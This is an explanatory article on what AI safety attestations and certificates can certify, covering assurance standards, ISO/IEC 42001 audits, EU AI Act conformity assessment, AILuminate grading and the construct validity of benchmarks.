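# What AI safety attestations certify while evaluation standards are unsettled

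## What an attestation is and what it needs

An attestation is a signed statement that reports the result of checking a named subject against stated criteria. Accountants issue attestations on company accounts, and inspectors on lifts and pressure vessels. Lenders, insurers and regulators rely on them because they mostly cannot do the checking themselves. Some of them now want attestations about artificial intelligence, which might cover a company's procedures for managing AI, a product that uses AI, or one version of a model.

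Much of this interest centres on frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information should verify these companies' safety claims and evaluate their systems and practices "against relevant standards". An auditor can attest only to what the criteria support, so the value of any AI safety attestation depends on whether AI safety has criteria settled enough to certify against.

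### The parts of an attestation

Certifying a steam boiler illustrates the parts of an attestation. Suppose a factory wants to run a boiler at 10 bar and the engineering code requires a test at 15 bar (both figures are illustrative). An engineer fills the boiler with cold water, raises the pressure to 15 bar, holds it there for thirty minutes, and looks for leaks and permanent bulging. Water barely compresses, so a weak shell will leak, whereas one full of steam might explode. An independent inspector watches the test, checks that the gauge is accurate, and signs a certificate.

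*International Standard on Assurance Engagements ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines general terms for the roles in this example. It is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) standard for checking things other than past financial accounts. Every engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the factory, answers for the thing being examined. The practitioner, here the inspector, is the independent professional who reaches the conclusion. The intended users, perhaps the factory's insurer and the safety regulator, will rely on the report. There is also a measurer or evaluator, here the engineer at the pump, who applies the criteria, and an engaging party, who commissions the work. These two roles may belong to the same three parties or to others.

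The subject matter is the boiler's ability to hold pressure. The criteria are the code's requirements that the boiler hold 15 bar for thirty minutes without leaking or bulging. The evidence is the gauge readings, the gauge's calibration record and what the inspector saw. The report is the certificate.

The IAASB also separates the underlying subject matter from the "subject matter information", which is the outcome of measuring it. If the engineer's log records 15 bar but the gauge read high and the true pressure was 13, the log contains a misstatement, which a good inspector will find. The IAASB calls the work an attestation engagement when the practitioner checks someone else's measurement, and a direct engagement when the practitioner does the measuring. Both end in an attestation in the wider sense used here. According to an older American text hosted by the City of Seattle, state accountancy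 laws use "attest" and "attestation" for different purposes and with different meanings.

### Declarations, certificates and accreditation

Engineers and product testers take their vocabulary from ISO/IEC 17000, a standard of definitions from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has shown that specified requirements are met. Under this definition, an attestation reports success. But an accountant may sign an adverse conclusion, so the broader definition at the head of this section includes the result, whether favourable or not.

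ISO/IEC 17000 classifies attestations by who makes them. A boiler maker that tests its own product and signs for it makes a first-party attestation, which the standard calls a declaration. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the object, such as the factory buying the boiler. A third party is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the object. Certification is third-party attestation of a product, process, person or system. Accreditation is third-party attestation that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a specified kind of assessment.

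A first-party declaration can be accurate and carefully prepared, but its signatory gains from a good result and controls what outsiders see of the testing. Brundage and colleagues compare it to companies "checking their own homework" and point to the poor record of that approach in other industries. An independent inspector solves this problem but still needs a standard to inspect against. Accreditation cannot supply that standard, because an accreditor judges only whether a body is competent to perform an assessment that somebody has already specified.

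### Suitable criteria

The accounting profession has tests for whether a set of criteria will bear a conclusion. In ISAE 3000 (Revised), IAASB lists five characteristics:

- **Relevance:** the criteria yield information that helps the intended users make decisions.
- **Completeness:** that information omits no factor that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- **Reliability:** different practitioners who apply the criteria in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
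- **Neutrality:** the information is free from bias.
- **Understandability:** the intended users can understand it.

In the United States, the corresponding text is section AT-C 105 of the attestation standards issued by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which lists four characteristics for suitable criteria: relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness. The audit firm Linford & Co notes in *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement* that the measurement may be qualitative or quantitative. Objectivity corresponds to neutrality in the international standard, and measurability roughly to reliability. *Clarified attestation standards issued*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that the international standard was the foundation for AT-C 105, which explains the overlap.

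A draft of February 2026 would amend the American text, AT-C 105, for engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026). Comments closed on 30 June 2026 with 23 responses, as AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026) shows. Practitioners use the existing section until a revision takes effect.

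Under these tests, the IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations. Brown (2026) argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that nobody can audit the claim "the system is fair", but an auditor can check whether a system selects people from different demographic groups at balanced rates, within a defined tolerance and by the method in a named standard. Even a clear criterion involves a choice. In the IAASB's example, one evaluator measures customer satisfaction by counting complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another counts repeat purchases within three months. The same business may do well on one measure and badly on the other.

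Without suitable criteria, the IAASB writes, any conclusion is "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". More evidence does not help, because nobody can tell what it should show. ISAE 3000 therefore requires a practitioner to determine whether the criteria are suitable before accepting the engagement. If they are unsuitable and the client cannot change them, the practitioner must decline to treat the job as an assurance engagement. If the law requires the practitioner to accept it anyway, the report cannot claim compliance with the standard. A practitioner who discovers the problem only after starting must consider withdrawing, and one who stays must give a qualified or adverse conclusion or disclaim any conclusion. American practice has had a similar rule for decades. A 2001 article in the Journal of Accountancy told practitioners to decline if they found the criteria unsuitable.

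If suitable criteria exist for one aspect of the subject, the practitioner may report on that aspect alone, though the report may have to make clear that it does not cover the whole. The criteria need not come from a public body. Unless there are signs to the contrary, the IAASB presumes that criteria in law are suitable, as are relevant criteria from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process. It calls these established criteria. Criteria written for a single engagement are also allowed if they do not mislead the intended users, but they are not presumed suitable and the practitioner has to examine them more closely. The users must always be able to see the criteria.

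### What the level of assurance measures

Practitioners offer two levels of assurance, which the IAASB defines by engagement risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the log is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and gives a conclusion in negative form, that nothing has come to their attention that causes them to believe the log is materially misstated.

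American accountants call the two services an examination and a review. They also count agreed-upon procedures as attestation, according to definitions published by CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms. In agreed-upon procedures, the practitioner performs listed steps and gives no opinion. The IAASB does not count this work as assurance.

According to the IAASB, practitioners ordinarily cannot quantify either level of assurance. Limited assurance ranges widely, from just above a trivial increase in the user's confidence to just below reasonable assurance. Reasonable assurance still falls short of certainty, because auditors test selectively, exercise judgment, and rely mostly on evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive.

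Limited and reasonable assurance describe how well the evidence supports a conclusion, not how safe the system is. The criteria determine what the conclusion is about. An inspector might have reasonable assurance that a boiler holds 2 bar, which is useless to a factory that runs at 10, and only limited assurance that another boiler holds 15. The inspector might also have reasonable assurance that a boiler leaked at 9 bar. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier audits also rank confidence. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out materially significant deception by the company and still report, with great confidence, that a model was dangerous.

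Offering limited instead of reasonable assurance does not make up for missing criteria. The IAASB explicitly states that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance.

### Standards for auditing and standards for the thing audited

The boiler certificate relies on two kinds of standard. ISAE 3000 and AT-C 105 are auditing standards, which govern the practitioner's independence, competence, evidence and reporting. The boiler code is a subject standard, which sets requirements for the boiler. A practitioner who follows every rule in ISAE 3000 still has no criteria for judging a boiler without the code.

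Brown applies this division to AI. He argues that the field keeps trying to reinvent the auditing half, which accountants settled long ago, when the shortage is in the subject half. His main evidence is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits, including of their recommendation and moderation algorithms. By his account, the European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and specified reasonable assurance. Auditors coped well with procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process and followed its stated policies. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because criteria for that were largely absent and each audit firm had to construct its own from the wording of the law. Brown adds that a company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages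 AI, and still deploy a biased hiring model.

Brown founded BABL AI, which sells audits of AI systems under ISAE 3000 and was among those that urged the Commission to adopt that standard. He therefore has a commercial reason to call the framework ready. But his most important point here is that the criteria are missing, which an auditor has little to gain from admitting.

The auditing standards are mature as general rules but still lack guidance for subjects that behave randomly, so Brown's claim about them needs some qualification. A company's accounts do not change each time an auditor reads them, whereas an AI system may answer the same question differently on each run. Brown himself lists as open questions how many answers make a sufficient sample and when variation between answers amounts to a material misstatement. He also lists the shortage of people trained in both assurance and AI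 testing.

### A working test for a settled standard

Suitable criteria are enough for an auditor to accept a job. Most readers of a safety certificate assume that someone other than the maker set the pass mark and that meeting it matters for safety, but suitable criteria guarantee neither. Neither accounting list expressly requires a pass mark, and both leave room for criteria written by the party being examined. A stricter test is therefore useful. The term "settled standard" and the five conditions in the table are this reference's own and come from neither ISO nor the accounting profession.

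| A settled standard is | The boiler code | "This model is safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Anyone can consult it | There is no text to consult |
| Written independently of the party checked | A committee wrote it, and no single maker controls the committee | Whoever makes the claim decides what "safe" means |
| Repeatably measurable | Two inspectors with true gauges will agree | Two testers may choose unrelated tests |
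| Equipped with a pass mark | 15 bar for thirty minutes, no leak, no bulge | None |
| Shown to track the safety property claimed | Mechanics and long experience connect the test to bursting | Nothing has been measured that could be compared with harm |

The boiler case is strongest in the last row. In a thin cylindrical shell, the stress around the wall is approximately *pD*/2*t*, where *p* is the pressure, *D* the diameter and *t* the wall thickness. For a shell 1 metre across and 10 millimetres thick, that gives about 50 megapascals at the working pressure of 10 bar and 75 at the test pressure of 15 bar. The test therefore puts 50% more stress on the wall than normal operation does, and engineers know from separate tests how much stress the steel can take. But a cold test does not reproduce the heat of a working boiler, and it cannot show whether the boiler will corrode next year or whether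 someone will wire a safety valve shut. A careful inspector therefore certifies that this boiler held this pressure on this date, without calling it safe.

The sentence about the model fails every row, but some of the failures are easy to fix. One could name the version and its safeguards, publish a list of 1,000 harmful requests written by outsiders, fix the number of runs, and require the model to refuse at least 990 requests in each run. The claim would then have a published text, independent authorship, a measurement others can repeat within statistical error, and a pass mark, so an auditor could check it and sign. It would still fail the fifth condition, because there is no formula like the one for the boiler wall that connects 990 refusals on a list to how the model responds when a determined person rephrases a request that isn't on it.

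## Which AI standards exist and what each one covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is the first international standard for managing AI. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work, but it contains no test that a model has to pass. ISO published the standard in December 2023 (ISO, 2023), and the European standards body CEN approved the same text as a European standard in March 2026.

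Other published criteria, including a graded test of chatbots, address model behavior more directly. ISO/IEC 42001 still warrants the most detail because accredited certifiers already issue certificates against it and at least one frontier developer holds one.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the order ISO uses for quality and information security. According to the text, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), a company must do the following:

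- **Clause 4, context:** decide what its AI systems are for, what role it plays in relation to them, whose expectations it will meet, and where the management system begins and ends.
- **Clause 5, leadership:** adopt an AI policy, fund the system and assign responsibility for it.
- **Clause 6, planning:** set criteria for acceptable risk, plan how to assess and treat risks, and set objectives.
- **Clause 7, support:** provide resources, competent staff and controlled records.
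- **Clause 8, operation:** carry out the risk assessments, risk treatment and impact assessments.
- **Clause 9, performance evaluation:** monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews.
- **Clause 10, improvement:** correct failures and remove their causes.

Clause 6 has the most bearing on safety. It requires the company to establish criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", which ISO does not supply. The company then assesses its risks, decides how to address them, and separately assesses how its systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. Because each company sets its own criteria, a hospital and a games studio can both use the standard, though they would tolerate very different errors. The drawback is that the company being audited decides which risks are acceptable.

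Annex A lists controls, ISO's word for measures that maintain or change a risk. Gierl's *ISO 42001* (2026) counts 38 of them. 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a help page from a seller of AI voice agents, groups them into nine areas, including data, the system life cycle, impact assessment and relations with third parties. A control might be a rule that a named manager must approve each release, or a procedure for recording where training data came from. ISO warns in its definition that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

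A company need not adopt all 38 controls in Annex A, and it may add its own. It writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and explains why it included or excluded each control. The statement must reflect every risk the company has identified and how it deals with that risk. Two certified companies can therefore use quite different controls, and a reader cannot tell which ones from the certificates alone.

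Annex C also lists safety as a possible objective, item C.2.9 in the contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), the Australian edition. The annex is informative, meaning it sets no requirements, so a company can choose other objectives.

### Choosing the scope

The company also chooses how much of itself to have certified. ISO's definition of an organisation includes part of a larger one, which could be a single department, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. AIQI adds that a newly formed company might seek certification before it is fully operational, if it can show that suitable policies, procedures and governance structures exist.

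A certificate's scope depends partly on the company's role. Gierl, who works for the certifier Schellman, says a company must formally determine its role towards each AI system in scope. For example, a bank that buys a chatbot built on another company's model might be certified for how it selects, configures and monitors the chatbot. Its certificate would not cover how the developer trained the model or tested it for dangerous knowledge, because the bank did neither.

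Certifiers can reject the scope a client proposes. Their rules require the scope to include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and the client's risk assessment must cover connections to services outside that scope. A company that put its customer service chatbot in scope would struggle to justify leaving out the team that changes the chatbot's instructions every week, but it could still leave out an unrelated research model.

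### How the audit works

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has two stages before certification and continues with shorter visits afterwards. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from the Indian accreditation board NABCB, reproduces many of the rules certifiers follow. NABCB uses it to review certifiers that want accreditation for the standard.

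In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system by reading the AI policy, the risk assessment and the other documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. They then report whether the client is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they examine whether the system works in practice and whether the client follows its own policies and procedures. Their methods include interviews, observation and review of records. Stage 2 typically takes one to three weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*.

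The auditors record each failure of the management system to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected every major nonconformity and must accept a plan for correcting each minor one. If it cannot verify the major corrections within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. People who did not carry out the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

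A certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits in the first and second years after the certification decision and a recertification audit in the third. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* puts the length of a surveillance audit at about a third of the initial audit's, roughly two to five days and sometimes more. In these audits, auditors usually concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and check only a sample of the Annex A controls. Even the initial audit relies on samples of records and interviews, and the audit report must carry a disclaimer saying so.

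### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 applies to certifiers, not to the companies that make or use AI. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It sets requirements for auditors' conduct and competence, and accreditation bodies such as NABCB check certifiers against it.

Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection. They also need at least one year of work related to AI systems, which can be part of those four years or alongside them, as well as 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. An audit leader must normally have taken part in at least three audits under an experienced auditor of AI management systems. Because few people had done such work when the standard appeared, information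 security audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication.

These rules probably produce auditors who can follow an AI company's risk process, but they do not guarantee expertise in every danger a frontier model might pose. One year of work on AI, for example, would not by itself qualify someone to judge whether a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons was adequate. The audit team may bring in technical experts, but they must work under an auditor's direction and may not act as auditors themselves.

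ISO/IEC 42006 also tightens the rules on independence. A certifier may not sell its clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security or data protection, advise them on risk management, or conduct their internal audits. It also may not outsource the certification work. It must have insurance, or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

Access to evidence could be a harder problem at a frontier developer, which may want to withhold source code or sensitive test results. Before the audit, the certifier must ask which relevant information the client cannot show. If the certifier decides it cannot audit the system adequately without that information, the audit cannot proceed until the client arranges access. This rule prevents a client from withholding a crucial record and still receiving a certificate, but only if the certifier recognises that the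 record is crucial.

The auditors must determine whether the management system is effective, whether the client has identified the controls that its risk assessment calls for, and whether it has achieved its stated objectives. A company with a polished policy but no evidence that anyone follows it should therefore fail stage 2, and the young company in AIQI's example would need more than a set of policies.

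### How a conforming company can ship an unsafe model

Suppose a developer identifies a risk that users will ask its model for instructions to make a toxic chemical. It decides to accept a filter that blocks at least 90% of such requests. Its engineers test a filter and find that it blocks 92%. They record the result, the responsible manager approves the release, and the company schedules another review in six months.

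An auditor could find that the company assessed the risk, chose a control, tested it against its own criterion and kept good records, even though 8% of requests still get through. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who made 12 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.92¹² ≈ 0.63). Attempts on a real filter would not be independent, and a user who learned from each refusal might do better. The company could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 and still release a model that most specialists would call unsafe.

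A good auditor might object that a 90% criterion is far too low for such a serious risk, or that the company's impact assessment ignored the possible victims. The audit rules allow both objections. But ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure that the auditor could cite, and another auditor might accept the company's reasoning.

An auditor who sees signs of an immediate and significant risk must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier. They may then change the audit or end it. Confidentiality rules generally stop the certifier from telling outsiders about a client without the client's consent, unless the law requires disclosure. A certifier can refuse or suspend a certificate, but these rules do not let it stop a model's release.

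Models may also change between audits. A certified client must tell its certifier without delay about anything that could affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in the rules are changes of ownership, senior managers, sites, scope and major processes. The release of a new model is not among them, although it might lead to one of these changes. AIQI wrote in an undated FAQ that it knew of no widely adopted standard that fully addressed whether a model performs consistently after retraining.

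ISO makes the fairly modest claim that an organisation can use conformity to generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability. Conformity has some value, because a company that must assess impacts, name responsible people and investigate failures is more likely to notice a dangerous model before release. The company also keeps records that can later show what it knew.

ISO/IEC 42001 does well against the five conditions for a settled standard when judged as a management standard. Anyone can buy it, an international committee wrote it, and certifiers have a defined basis for granting or refusing a certificate. Its repeatability is less certain because auditors have to judge whether a company's controls are adequate for its risks. As a standard for model safety, it fails the pass-mark condition because the company sets its own pass mark, and its requirements don't tie a certificate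 to a measured rate of harm.

### Which frontier developers hold certificates

In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate (Anthropic, 2025). Schellman issued it under accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating AI risks, but the announcement did not state the certificate's scope.

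An Anthropic help article on its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, lists the certificate and directs users of the consumer plans to a separate article. This suggests that the certificate covers commercial products, but it does not settle how much of the company's model development is covered. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also records the certificate without stating its scope. The certificate itself must state its scope, and the general certification rules require the certifier to supply that scope on request.

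Microsoft's certificates name particular services. Microsoft (2025) reported a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat, issued by Mastermind, a certifier accredited by the International Accreditation Service. Microsoft also reports certification for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, a service through which customers use AI models. A certificate for the management system behind a catalogue of models does not certify each model in it.

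In July 2026, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) listed three independent audit programmes for eight enterprise products, and ISO/IEC 42001 was not among them. The three were SOC 2 Type 2, an accountants' report on controls such as security, and two ISO standards for information security and privacy. Six of the products were in scope for all three. These audits are relevant to a customer worried about leaked data, but they were not designed to show whether a model will help someone carry out a cyberattack.

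Anthropic's certificate and Microsoft's certificate for 365 Copilot were issued before the publication of ISO/IEC 42006, which contains the final specialist rules on auditors' competence and conduct. The certifiers were already accredited, and they can apply the new rules in later surveillance and recertification audits.

### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems as products, so its standards serve a different purpose from ISO/IEC 42001. The Act imposes its main product requirements on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or in some kinds of biometric identification. These requirements cover risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

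Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means regulators presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but only those. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that supports the Act. They draft it, consult national members and publish it, and the Commission then decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies once the standard is cited, though regulators can still challenge it with evidence.

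CEN's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 therefore does not by itself create this presumption. CEN adopted the ISO text unchanged, and that text covers an organisation's practices, while AIQI notes that the Act focuses on how individual systems are developed and deployed. CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system that the Act requires providers to have.

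In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the first set of standards by the end of April 2025. They missed that date. In October 2025, the draft of prEN 18286 reached public enquiry, when national members and others comment on the text. CEN and CENELEC's other projects include standards for risk management, datasets, bias, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. By the end of 2025, the Commission had cited no harmonised standard for the Act's high-risk requirements, so providers had no presumption of conformity to rely on.

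### Conformity assessment under Article 43

Conformity assessment is how a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 often does not require an outside inspector.

A company that sells software to rank job applicants uses a procedure called internal control. It checks its own quality management system, checks the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity. ISO's term for this declaration is a first-party attestation, although the company is legally responsible for it and regulators can inspect the documents.

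If the provider of a biometric system has fully applied harmonised standards, or official substitutes called common specifications, it may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this work. If suitable standards don't exist, or the provider hasn't fully applied them, it must normally use a notified body. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. AI in products such as medical devices, which certain EU safety laws already cover, goes through the assessment procedure in those laws.

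Until the standards are available, the recruitment company can still assess itself, but it must interpret the Act's general wording without them. A biometric company can't assess itself during that time and needs a notified body. AIQI reported in its FAQ that it knew of no notified bodies, because most member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would designate them. The FAQ gives no date for this statement, so some may have been designated since.

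The Act sets requirements for methods and some for results, but it sets few numerical thresholds. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are defined in advance and suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A harmonised standard could set exact thresholds for a narrow use, but for a wide range of products it is more likely to specify how providers should choose, test and justify their own.

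### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Frontier models mostly come under a separate part of the Act, for general-purpose AI models. That part does not require a certificate or the conformity assessment in Article 43. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

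The Commission published a voluntary code of practice for these duties in July 2025. Developers can use it to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Signing the code does not give them the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard, and they still have to show that they keep the code's commitments.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, evaluations should be scientifically rigorous and reproducible, and the people who conduct them should have relevant expertise and enough time, computing power and access to the model. Signatories should bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own staff. They may omit this step if the model is as safe as a similar model that has already been through the process, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

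The code therefore prescribes a method and includes conditions for evaluators, but each signatory defines measurable tiers of risk for its own models and explains why the risk in a given tier is acceptable. These tiers are more useful than a promise to act responsibly, because outsiders with access to the evidence can check whether a model has reached one. But two developers can measure the same capability and set different limits on acceptable risk, as they can under ISO/IEC 42001.

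### Documents on how to test AI

An auditor examining a model instead of a management system needs test procedures, and the ISO/IEC 42119 series is meant to supply some of them. Its second part, a technical specification from 2025, applies established software testing practice to AI systems and explains how to plan tests around the risks of a particular system. Other parts were still in preparation when it appeared, including one on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures.

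These documents prescribe methods that a tester could use to design a better test of a medical chatbot, but someone else would still have to decide how many dangerous answers are too many. AIQI also points to two older documents that may help, ISO/IEC 4213 and ISO/IEC 29119-11, and to draft work on measures for language systems that includes detecting hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

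A draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deals more directly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), published in January 2026, covers how to define what an evaluation should measure, choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyse and report the results.

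A small change in test procedure can change a model's score. A model allowed a calculator and ten attempts at each problem will usually solve more than the same model with no tools and one attempt. A report that gives only the percentage solved would not show that difference. The NIST draft could help two laboratories run comparable tests and explain the uncertainty in their results. It is voluntary guidance and does not set a score above which a model counts as safe.

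Of the five conditions, ISO's and NIST's testing documents mainly help with repeatable measurement. A contract or regulation could cite either and add a pass mark, but the fifth condition would still have to be met.

### AIUC-1, AILuminate and AEF-1

Private organisations can develop standards faster than ISO or the European standards bodies, and some have written criteria for products that ISO/IEC 42001 does not test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Its requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

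AIUC-1 combines controls on the company with technical tests of the agent. An auditor might check that a customer service agent has limits on what it can refund, while a tester tries to trick it into exceeding them. The scheme requires repeat technical testing during the year, which suits products that change often. It mainly prescribes a method, though it can also require a result, such as preventing a particular failure. Its link to insurance gives the scheme's owner a reason to find real risks, because an insurer loses money when it misjudges them. But the owner also benefits when more customers seek certification, so strict criteria are not always in its interest.

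MLCommons, an industry consortium that also runs benchmarks for computing hardware, tests models directly. In December 2024 it released version 1.0 of AILuminate, a benchmark that gives a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, privacy and help with indiscriminate weapons. A set of evaluator models judges whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules. MLCommons released some prompts for practice and kept others hidden so that developers could not train their models on the official test.

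AILuminate sets standards for a chatbot's results and gives it one of five grades. Four of the grades depend on how often the chatbot breaks the rules, relative to the rate for a reference built from openly available models. "Poor" means more than three times the reference rate, "Fair" between 1.5 and three times, "Good" between half and 1.5 times, and "Very Good" less than half. "Excellent" requires a rate below 0.1%, regardless of the reference rate.

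For example, if the reference breaks the rules on 2% of prompts, a chatbot that breaks them on 1% to 3% earns "Good". On a test of 12,000 prompts, that is 120 to 360 unacceptable responses. The grade may help a buyer compare chatbots, but "Good" does not mean harmful answers are almost absent.

AILuminate meets more of the five conditions than most of the schemes here. Its grading rules are public, a consortium rather than a single developer wrote them, and its scores can be repeated within limits. However, AI companies belong to the consortium, which makes it somewhat less independent, and outsiders cannot inspect the hidden prompts. Like any fixed list of requests, it is weakest on the fifth condition. Because it uses single prompts, it also doesn't test long conversations or what the model might do as an agent with tools.

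AEF-1, from a group of independent evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. These conditions matter when a developer pays for a test, decides which version of the model the evaluator can use, or wants to approve the report. An evaluation adds little to the developer's own claims if the evaluator can't access the relevant model or isn't free to report a bad result.

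AEF-1 prescribes only how to arrange and conduct an evaluation. It does not specify tests for chemical weapons, cyberattacks or any other danger, and it has no pass mark for the model. It is therefore closer to an auditing standard such as ISAE 3000 than to the boiler code.

### What each standard can support

The wording in the final column is illustrative. For a document with no certification scheme, the column gives a statement that a tester or company could make after following the document.

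| Standard and issuer | Subject matter | Pass mark | Accreditation | Sentence that a certificate or report supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, ISO and IEC | An organisation's AI management system, within a chosen scope | No unresolved major nonconformity, and accepted plans for minor ones | National accreditors assess certifiers | "This part of the company has a management system that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001." |
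| ISO/IEC 42006, ISO and IEC | A certifier of AI management systems | Conformity with rules on competence, independence and audits | The accreditor applies the standard | "This certifier is competent to audit AI management systems." |
| Harmonised standards for the EU AI Act, CEN and CENELEC | Mainly high-risk AI systems and their providers' processes | Depends on the standard | Member states designate notified bodies where the Act requires them | "This system conforms to the cited standard and is presumed to meet the requirements it covers." |
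| Code of practice for general-purpose AI, European Commission | A developer's handling of its models | The developer sets its own risk tiers | None | "The developer followed these commitments for this model." |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series, ISO and IEC | Testing of AI systems | None for safety | None specific to the series | "We planned and ran these tests by the stated method." |
| AI 800-2 draft, NIST | Automated benchmark tests of language models | None | None | "We ran and reported this benchmark using these practices." |
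| AIUC-1, Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | An AI agent and the controls around it | Conformity with the scheme's requirements | The scheme approves its auditors | "This agent met the AIUC-1 requirements at the time of assessment." |
| AILuminate, MLCommons | A chatbot's responses to a set of prompts | Five grades, with no single pass mark | None; MLCommons runs the official test | "This version earned this grade on this version of AILuminate." |
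| AEF-1, AI Evaluator Forum | The conditions of a third-party evaluation | Minimum conditions for the evaluation, none for the model | None | "The evaluator worked under the AEF-1 conditions." |

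## Why test results do not yet give a pass mark for safety

Most of the standards above leave others to decide what score a model needs to count as safe. A regulator or auditor might try to set that score from existing tests. Suppose the worry is that a model will help criminals break into company networks. The tester has to choose tasks that represent this danger, get the model to do its best on them, score its attempts and compare the score with a limit. Someone then has to argue that the result holds for real users. Competent testers disagree at every step, often by enough to turn a pass into a fail.

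### Choosing tasks that represent the risk

Social scientists would call the ability to attack a network a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly. Testers instead measure performance on chosen tasks, and construct validity is the degree to which the score supports a claim about the construct. For instance, multiple-choice questions about network security may show only that a model has learned textbook material. Having the model break into a simulated network is closer to the real danger, but the simulation may have no staff who would notice an intruder.

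In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. For each one, they examined what it was meant to measure, the task used to measure it, the scoring and the claim its creators made. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. One tester might count any answer to a question about explosives as harmful, while another counts only answers that go beyond what an encyclopedia contains.

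Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out tests that companies never submitted to a conference, and only 8.1% of its benchmarks concerned alignment. The review is good evidence about research habits, but it does not measure how often safety tests produce wrong results.

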